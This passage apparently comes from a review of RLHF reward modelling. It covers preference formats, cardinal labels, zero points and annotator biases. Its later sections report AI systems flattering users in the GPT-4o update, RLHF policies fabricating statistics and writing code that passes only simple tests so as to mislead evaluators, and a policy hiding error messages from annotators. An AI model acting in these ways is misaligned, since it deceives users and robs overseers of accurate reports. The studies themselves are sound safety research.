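Zhao and colleagues tested whether comparisons discourage careful reasoning in practice. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, only one of which included backtracking. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for an annotator, chose the answer without backtracking for a large majority of them. This is consistent with their theory, but it is reasonable to prefer the more direct of two correct answers. The test also left out cases in which the answer with backtracking would have been preferred because it corrected a mistake.

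### Whether inconsistent choices reveal strength

Defenders of the Bradley–Terry model can reply that real annotators are not perfectly consistent, and that their inconsistency shows how strong their preferences are. If annotators choose one response over another 90% of the time, the model gives it twice the score lead it would have if they chose it 75% of the time.

Noisy comparisons show how strong a preference is only if noise depends on strength in the same way on every prompt. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses, and suppose the annotator chooses the better one with probability σ(s · Δ), where s measures how consistent they are on that prompt. The reward model then learns s · Δ instead of Δ. If s is twice as large on one prompt as on another, a gain of 1 on the first prompt will outweigh a loss of 1.5 on the second in the learned reward.

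In the ten-prompt example, suppose s is 0.2 on every prompt. The annotator would then choose the new model about 55% of the time on each of the nine prompts and 2% of the time on the tenth. The fitted gaps would be 0.2 on each of the nine and −4 on the tenth, for a total of −2.2, so the reward model would correctly rate the new model as worse. But if all ten differences are equally easy to see, the annotator might pick the better response 95% of the time on every prompt. Each gap would then have a size of log 19, or about 2.9, and the reward model would wrongly rate the new model as better by a total of about 24.

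Whitfill and Slocum give a similar example. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and nearly everyone would prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are the same, although the second improvement matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum also object that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, which can't show how often people would choose each response. That objection is weaker, because a reward model can estimate frequencies from many similar pairs.

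Zhao and colleagues point out that a developer would also need to know the formula that connects noise to value. RLHF uses the logarithm of Bradley and Terry's strength p as the reward. If p itself is the value to the user, the better response is preferred 67% of the time whether the two are worth 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.8 and 0.4, although the second gap is four times as large. Comparisons then reveal ratios of value but not differences. Zhao and colleagues prove that in this case the loss can grow at least in proportion to m.

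The consistency s may also depend on how much attention the annotator pays. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, comparisons can't separate reward from attention or from habits such as favouring concise answers. Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly fit choices driven by such a habit, so a good fit doesn't show that the scores measure considered value.

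### Asking what an improvement is worth

Information about how much better one response is, beyond which one is better, is called cardinal. To collect it, Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a method from economics. They asked annotators for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. If w is that amount for moving from response y to response y′, the reward model minimises the average of

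(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this method sets a target for the gap in reward between two responses. An improvement worth $20 should produce a gap twenty times as large as one worth $1. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough accurate data, maximising this reward finds the most preferred feasible model. The proof assumes that each extra dollar always has the same value to the annotator.

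Five annotators labelled over 25,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' data and Chatbot Arena. The payments were hypothetical, and some annotators gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. The researchers divided each annotator's values by their standard deviation to put them on a similar scale across annotators. Annotators reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10% longer per pair than just choosing. On a small shared set, their labels agreed about 67% of the time, within the usual range for ordinary comparisons.

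Two examples suggest that the amounts were meaningful. A complete answer about data structures was worth 6.34 more than a response that contained only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A more formal and informative explanation of the nuclear family was worth only 0.13 more than a chatty one.

The researchers then compared DPO with a cardinal version that fits the stated amounts. In the first experiment, two small models differed on only three prompts, so an annotator could judge which was better overall. Across 401 tests, the cardinal version favoured the annotator's preferred model 90.3% of the time, and DPO did so 83.3% of the time. In the 48 tests where the methods disagreed, the cardinal version was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. Both counted as right if the annotator was indifferent. This is good evidence that people's stated amounts help predict their overall preferences. However,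 the researchers chose this version of the test after a promising pilot, which may have inflated the difference.

The second experiment used a reward model in place of annotators and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy. The cardinal version achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But it received the exact reward differences, so the result shows what error-free cardinal labels could achieve.

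The third experiment used the real labels, and its results are much less clear. On held-out pairs, the trained models picked the preferred response 51.6% of the time with cardinal labels and 51.1% with DPO, both barely better than guessing. Weighting pairs by the amounts annotators had stated raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, at 66.7% compared with 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, the cardinal policy beat GPT-4's answers 5.9% of the time and the DPO policy 3.8%. The results also varied widely with β. At 0.01, the cardinal version picked the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%, but at 0.25 both did so only 34% of the time.

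Whitfill and Slocum also offer two unconvincing statistical arguments against Bradley–Terry. The first is that the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, but the model assumes logistic noise in each choice, not a logistic distribution of gaps across a dataset. The second is that the cardinal version's squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower than DPO's, but the cardinal version was trained on that measure. Even with random amounts, it would have learned to predict values near the average, which could have given it a lower error than DPO's more varied predictions.

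### Grades, ratings, ties and rankings

Developers can also ask for strength in less unusual ways. For the ten-prompt example, adding up the labels in each format might give these totals:

| Format | Nine small gains | One disaster | Total for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | +1 each | −1 | +8 |
| Choice with ties allowed | 0 each | −1 | −1 |
| Graded comparison with three levels of strength | +1 each | −3 | +6 |
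| Difference between ratings from 1 to 5 | +1 each | −4 | +5 |
| Willingness to pay | +$1 each | −$20 | −$11 |

Grades and ratings reduce the error here but don't remove it, because their scales are too short to show how bad the disaster is. The steps on a scale also need not be equal in value, and Whitfill and Slocum note that the gap between a 1 and a 5 need not be worth any particular multiple of a smaller gap.

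Grades and ratings can still help a reward model rank responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared the two formats on the same responses. The grades worked best as multipliers on the Bradley–Terry loss, which gave stronger preferences more influence on training. This beat both the ordinary loss and a loss with a margin (see the section on disputed labels). The resulting model scored 92.7% on the original RewardBench, and one trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. Training on ratings first and grades second gave 93.7%. These differences are small, and they measure ranking accuracy, not whether any of these models would give a disaster the right weight.

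The feedback format can change the judgement as well as its precision. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and rankings of the same responses were often inconsistent, even with three annotators for each. In one case, the annotators who ranked the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but the other received higher ratings. The researchers attribute the inconsistency to systematic differences in what people notice when rating and when ranking, which collecting more ratings would not remove.

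Grades can even make a ranking less accurate. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves this for a method that ranks items by their average result. With enough comparisons, the method makes fewer mistakes if it counts only wins and losses. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, and call the difference slight (1) or strong (2) equally often. Scoring each choice as +1 or −1 gives an average of 0.2 with a variance of 0.96. Using the grades gives an average of 0.3 with a variance of 2.41. The grades increase the standard deviation by a larger proportion than the average, so the developer needs about 12% more comparisons for the same reliability.

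Xu and colleagues' theorem relies on the strong assumption that the true difference between two items affects which one wins but not the grade. In their model, people are just as likely to report a strong preference when the items are nearly equal as when they are far apart, so the grades contain only noise. If people give higher grades to larger differences, keeping the grades could improve the ranking. The theorem concerns the order of items, so it doesn't conflict with Whitfill and Slocum's theorem about trade-offs.

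Ties need no numerical scale. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses a generalised Bradley–Terry model that allows them. In a common version,

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θ · e^r(B)),

where θ is at least 1, and the probability of a tie is whatever remains after A's and B's chances of winning. With θ = 2, two equal responses tie a third of the time. If A scores 2 higher, A wins 79% of the time, B wins 6% and they tie 15%. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. This gives the right answer in the ten-prompt example, but it can't distinguish a serious mistake from a catastrophic one, so they recommend it only for tasks where a coarse measure of success is enough.

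Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank several responses to save time. Raheja and Pochhi note that such rankings also help to identify hidden types of annotator. But rankings contain no more information than pairs do about the strength of preferences across prompts.

Comparing responses to different prompts can sometimes show which of two differences in quality is larger. Suppose an annotator ranks a correct medical answer first, a good joke second, a weak joke third and a dangerous medical answer last. Both jokes fall between the two medical answers, so the difference between the medical answers must be larger than the difference between the jokes. If the two ranges only partly overlapped, the ranking wouldn't show which difference was larger. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that comparisons across prompts trained better reward models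 than comparisons within a prompt. However, the labels came from a gold reward model, and people may find it much harder to decide whether a joke is better than a medical answer.

Decision time is another possible measure of preference strength, and it requires no extra question. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence for one option builds up at a speed equal to the difference in reward, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. The average choice (+1 for A and −1 for B) divided by the average decision time is then proportional to the difference in reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this ratio to recover preference strength. If an annotator always chooses A, but takes 2 seconds on one pair and 8 on another, the difference in reward is four times as large for the first pair.

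Response times should help most when preferences are strong, according to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024). Annotators then choose almost unanimously, so the share who pick each option gives little information about how strong the preference is. But decision time may reflect how easy a difference is to see rather than how much it matters. An annotator might reject a spelling mistake as quickly as dangerous advice. Reading speed and the length of the responses also affect decision time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) offers a loss function that tolerates small errors in the model of response times, and *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times to learn preference strength. Neither approach can correct for quick decisions about trivial differences if they look the same in the data as quick decisions about important ones.

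A developer may not need cardinal labels for every pair. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem by Amanatidis and colleagues that, with m strategies, asking on the order of (log m)² questions about value is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 would quadruple the number of questions. The developer could ask annotators to flag especially poor responses, which in the ten-prompt example would mean marking one answer. The theorem assumes accurate answers, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to collect them.

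### Separate scores for each quality

A comparison also doesn't record why the annotator preferred one response. If the preferred response is both longer and more accurate, training with the Bradley–Terry loss rewards both features. Separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and verbosity would show which of these the annotator valued, and written criteria can too. A reward model trained on separate ratings is called multi-attribute or multi-objective.

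Ratings of several attributes are harder to collect than pairwise choices. Human ratings are expensive to gather in large numbers, and ratings from language models are often poor. Multi-attribute models have therefore usually been weaker than models trained on large sets of comparisons.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, found that the two kinds of training help each other. They attached two heads to one language model, so that both use the same internal features. The first head learns from choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second learns to predict the separate ratings with a squared-error loss.

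One experiment tested 2-billion-parameter reward models on prompts unlike the training data, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to measure quality. The gold score fell in best-of-n with one earlier remedy for reward hacking, and in PPO with another that separates length from quality. Averaging the scores of separately trained Bradley–Terry and multi-attribute models worked better than either remedy, but in best-of-n it did worse than an ordinary reward model because the multi-attribute model was weak. A model trained jointly on pairwise choices and multi-attribute scores beat all of these in both settings. Training on choices also improved the multi-attribute scores enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

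The researchers suggest that a policy can't get a high multi-attribute score by improving one quality and neglecting the others. This is doubtful when the score is an average, because a gain in one quality can offset a loss in another. Their other explanation, that the ratings improve the shared features, fits the results better. The Bradley–Terry head alone performed about as well as the average of both heads, so the benefit didn't depend on using the separate scores during optimisation. Because the gold model gave only one overall score, the test also couldn't show whether the policy balanced the qualities well.

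The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each quality, as with separate questions about helpfulness and safety, and the right weights may differ between a medical question and a request for a joke.

### The missing zero point

A Bradley–Terry reward model can rank two bad answers but can't show that both are unacceptable, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. Best-of-n sampling will still return the better one. A medical chatbot would need a meaningful zero point to decide when to refer a question to a person instead of answering it.

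Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, set this zero by letting annotators reject every response. Rejection has a fixed score of 0, and the probability of choosing response i is

e^R(i) / (1 + Σ e^R(j)),

where the sum runs over all the responses shown. A response's score R is therefore the logarithm of how many times more often people choose it than reject everything. A positive score counts as acceptable.

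Suppose that for one prompt, 60% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 10% reject both. The scores are log(60/10) = 1.8 for A and log(30/10) = 1.1 for B. For another prompt, 20% choose A, 10% choose B and 70% reject both, so the scores are log(20/70) = −1.3 and log(10/70) = −1.9. People who choose a response prefer A by two to one in both cases, so an ordinary reward model would learn the same gap of 0.7. Only the rejections show that most people find both responses to the second prompt unacceptable.

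A zero point doesn't make best-of-n safe by itself. If a prompt is so hard that all the policy's responses are bad, and the reward model wrongly scores 5% of bad responses above zero, a single draw passes 5% of the time. With 32 draws, at least one passes 81% of the time. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as n grows. They choose a threshold τ such that

F(τ)ⁿ = F(0),

where F(τ) is the share of responses to hard prompts that score at or below τ. For n = 32 in this example, only about one bad response in 600 may score above τ, which brings the overall risk back to 5%.

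The experiment used film reviews, a 270-million-parameter language model and a sentiment classifier in place of annotators. A review counted as acceptable if the classifier judged it positive. As n rose from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of bad reviews that the reward model accepted rose from 104 to 210. Drawing two batches of 16 and applying the higher thresholds cut that number to 63, while average quality fell only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466. The failure rate is uncertain, because the paper reports 1,000 test prompts but its 88% precision for ordinary best-of-n implies about 1,750 accepted reviews.

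The simulated annotators also followed the assumed choice formula exactly. Real annotators may differ in how readily they reject responses, in which case the zero point would depend on who did the labelling. The quality labels in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* offer another way to set a standard, but they too require people to agree on what counts as good or bad.

Some projects already collect the information they need for a zero point. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark that neither response was valid, but, as Rho and Lee point out, its developers removed those pairs before training.

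## What annotators reward by mistake

Whether annotators choose, grade or reject responses, they can judge them only by what they notice. Collecting more labels averages out mistakes that differ between annotators, but if most annotators favour the same irrelevant feature, such as length or a confident tone, it only measures that bias more precisely.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good responses, one of which compliments the user, and 56% of them choose the compliment. The Bradley–Terry loss gives the compliment a score advantage of log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. At β = 0.1, optimising the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of a compliment by e^2.4, or about 11. If 8% of the reference policy's responses contained a compliment, about 49% of the trained policy's responses would. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar rise in list-format answers,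 and their ensembles did not prevent it.

The compliment also raises the score with little KL divergence. Increasing its frequency from 8% to 49% uses about 0.6 nats. For a problem that the policy now solves once in a thousand attempts, raising the success rate to 49% would use about 2.7 nats. Under a KL penalty, training therefore favours the compliment unless a correct answer earns much more reward.

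Majority voting would exaggerate this bias, as it does any other split. With 101 annotators per pair, the majority would prefer the compliment in about 89% of pairs.

### Length and formatting

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain from RLHF came from length alone. Researchers had already noticed that RLHF lengthens responses but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. The team trained 7-billion-parameter policies on human comparisons of long answers (WebGPT), technical questions with labels derived from upvotes, and synthetic dialogues. PPO raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on the technical questions and from 59 to 94 on the dialogues.

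The team grouped responses by length into 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. The average gain within ranges was only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% for the dialogues and 53% for the technical questions. The WebGPT estimate is rough because few responses before and after training had similar lengths, but it was still only 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer.

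They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, while ordinary PPO beat it in 58%. On the dialogues the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may themselves favour length. That can't be the whole explanation, however, because simply choosing the longest of eight WebGPT responses gave longer answers than the formula did and won only 48% of the time.

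Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, it compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and with a padded version of the same correct answer (477 words on average). An unbiased model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model preferred the padded answers, but several recent ones, whose developers had curated the data to discourage verbosity, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long.

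Formatting biases include a preference for extra paragraphs, bold text or exclamation marks. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures all of these by counting characters. Reward models have become much better at resisting such biases. The newer Skywork model did much better than the older one on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, which, according to *BiasReducer* (2026), test conflicts between style and quality.

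### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the responses, and the researchers, acting as experts, carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

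| Requested tone | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, although their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The experts found the most errors in those same responses. They checked only about 60 responses for each tone, so the differences between tones in their results are uncertain, but the gap between the two groups is too large for chance to explain. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

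Overall quality ratings correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68). The correlation doesn't show which caused the other, since good answers may also sound more confident. In a separate analysis, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals did.

Reward models still penalise hedging. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the five models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it, although readers of the hedged version would at least know it might be wrong.

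### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to seek a user's approval in undesirable ways, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of responses from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a logistic regression predicted the annotators' choices from the results. The regression was correct on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

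Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether annotators chose a response. But no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful responses. The bias is therefore about as large as in the compliment example.

The team also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred it, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the false response 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had used a reward model to select each false response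 from 4,096 samples. The results therefore show how annotators might fare against a heavily optimised policy, but they don't measure how often ordinary responses fool annotators.

Optimisation against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback on users' work became more biased, and it repeated more of their mistakes. But best-of-n sampling with up to 32 samples reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured.

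More recent studies suggest that annotators are only part of the cause of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that chosen responses were, on average, only somewhat more validating than rejected ones. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages in three open models. Most of it came from pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations, and preference training often added little or nothing.

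These findings weaken the claim that human choices create sycophancy, but the reward still matters. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and argue that a reward model that strongly penalised it should have trained it out. Current reward models don't do this reliably. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares reward models' average scores for 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt, and reports that models with different architectures favoured agreement on similar shares of prompts.

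### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

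A small change in weights can have this effect. As an invented example, suppose the main reward lowers a flattering response's score by 1 and user ratings raise it by 3. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 lower the combined score by 0.2, while weights of 0.7 and 0.3 raise it by 0.2. At β = 0.1, training would divide the odds of flattery by about 7 with the first weights and multiply them by about 7 with the second. OpenAI gives no weights or measurements in its account, and calls its explanation an early assessment.

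The tests OpenAI used to decide on a release didn't measure sycophancy. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also been added to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, such a trial will count more flattery as an improvement.

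### Persuading evaluators of wrong answers

Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it, but training can also make errors harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy of the same size wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program.

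The time limits applied to the evaluators, not to the training labels. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on human judgements made without a time limit, and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The team chose this reward because its evaluators tended to write a few simple tests themselves. Passing the two tests predicted the evaluators' verdicts better (correlation 0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

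| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so nearly all the apparent improvement was false. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the policy was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

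The trained policies invented statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. One of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but had an error that was easier to find.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. These policies gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, the models were small, and the study doesn't show how much more time or expertise the evaluators would have needed to avoid being misled.

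### When annotators can't see the fault

A policy that uses software tools does much of its work out of the annotator's sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this situation, which they call partial observability. The annotator sees an observation o, forms a belief about what might have happened, and judges the response by its expected value under that belief:

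G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s),

where s is a possible course of events, G(s) is its true value and B(s | o) is the probability the annotator gives it. Standard RLHF learns G_obs in place of G.

One of their examples is a policy that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 2, a failure with a visible error −1, a failure with a hidden error −3, and not trying 0. Installation succeeds half the time. If the log doesn't mention the software, the annotator thinks there is a 10% chance that the policy hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so they value the result at −0.3.

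| Behaviour | True average value | Average value to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Don't try | 0 | −0.3 |
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | −0.5 | 0.85 |

RLHF trains the policy to hide errors, which is the worst of the three options. This changes only if the annotator's suspicion rises above one third, because the annotator then rates a silent log below a visible error.

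Lang and colleagues prove that such failures take two forms. For any policy, the average value to the annotator minus the true average value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference must be larger for a policy that looks best but isn't than for one that is truly best but doesn't look it, because the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. The first policy must therefore cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. They call more overestimation "deceptive inflation", as with the hidden errors, and less underestimation "overjustification", in which the policy puts effort into proving its work at the expense of the result. If an annotator assumes that a silent log means nobody installed the software, the policy may learn to produce long logs that the user doesn't want.

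The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation and that the annotator judges consistently. Neither assumption makes this annotator worse than a real one, so closer attention alone wouldn't solve the problem.

The researchers also tried including the annotator's beliefs in the reward model. In four small simulations, the standard method never found the best policy, while the modified one found it in three, once by luck. To use the modified method, developers would need to know what each annotator believes, and even that may not be enough. A successful installation looks the same to the annotator whether or not the policy was suppressing errors, so developers can't learn from comparisons how much the annotator would object to the suppression.

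### Approval now and approval after checking

Annotators may also approve of a response at first and reject it after checking. Hosking and colleagues' table and Wen and colleagues' results both measure this kind of gap. In the reading task, people with no time limit had established the correct answers, but evaluators with three minutes approved about two thirds of the trained policies' wrong answers. But both studies compare different groups of people, so they don't show how often one person would change their mind.

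*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking for ratings later may not be enough. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites work by Cheng and colleagues showing that users can both prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships. Someone who never discovers that the advice was bad has no reason to lower their rating. The developer would need to give people new information, such as a fact-check or the outcome of following the advice, before asking again.

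### Removing a known bias

Developers can subtract a penalty for length from the reward. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, PPO failed to improve the reward on two of the three datasets. Developers can also balance the training data so that the longer response wins no more often than the shorter one. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On the dialogues, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

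A length penalty that works can create a different bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against the Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the responses, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels in all the runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that hedging takes words, so at 4 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.4 points.

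Lamparth and colleagues prove that removing a bias, overcorrecting it and replacing it with another can all give identical results in tests on a fixed set of responses, even if the tester knows the true reward. They recommend optimising at least two policies against the corrected reward and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the output. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another.

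Training pairs that differ only in the biased feature are more specific. If the developer labels them as ties, they pull the feature's score advantage towards zero, but they have to outweigh the existing data. In the compliment example, adding one tie for every original pair would only halve the score advantage, lowering the compliment's win rate from 56% to 53%.

Fein and colleagues use such pairs without retraining the reward model. They take the average difference between the model's internal states for the two versions, scale it to a vector p of length 1, and remove that direction from each new state h:

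h′ = h − (p · h) p.

This correction significantly reduced the biases against long and hedged answers without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. Afterwards, the models preferred direct answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged ones on questions they got wrong, which is the pattern a developer would want. The method didn't work well for sycophancy, which a single direction doesn't capture. Developers also have to know about a bias before they can build the pairs needed to correct it.

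### Written criteria, assistance and automatic checks

A rubric is a list of written criteria on which a person or language model scores each response. A reward model can combine these scores using a weight for each criterion, which lets the developer see what it rewards. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted such weights to choices made by Gemma, a Google language model, guided by Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. The paper then trained three policies with a penalty for sycophancy. Feedback from all three depended less on whether the user had said they liked the text, even for types of text not in the training data.

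The criteria can vary by prompt. *Omni-Reward* (2025) lets people state them in free-form text, so the preferred response can depend on what the user asked for. Either way, someone has to think of the criterion, and whoever applies it has to notice when a response fails it. Annotators also find it hard to keep criteria separate. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, people rated responses as less factual when the responses belonged to a different prompt, although the facts hadn't changed.

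AI assistance is meant to help annotators notice more. A language model can break a task into parts, write test cases, criticise a response or debate its merits with another model. Wen and colleagues point out that few studies have tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter most here. An assistant trained on the same preferences as the policy may miss the same errors.

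Wen and colleagues' policies trained on true correctness show the benefit of checking answers automatically, but their programming experiment shows the limits. The reward there was also an automatic check, and the policy learned to pass two simple tests while failing many of the others in the full set, which averaged 34 per problem. Nobody can write such tests for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says people had started to seek from ChatGPT by the time of the GPT-4o update.
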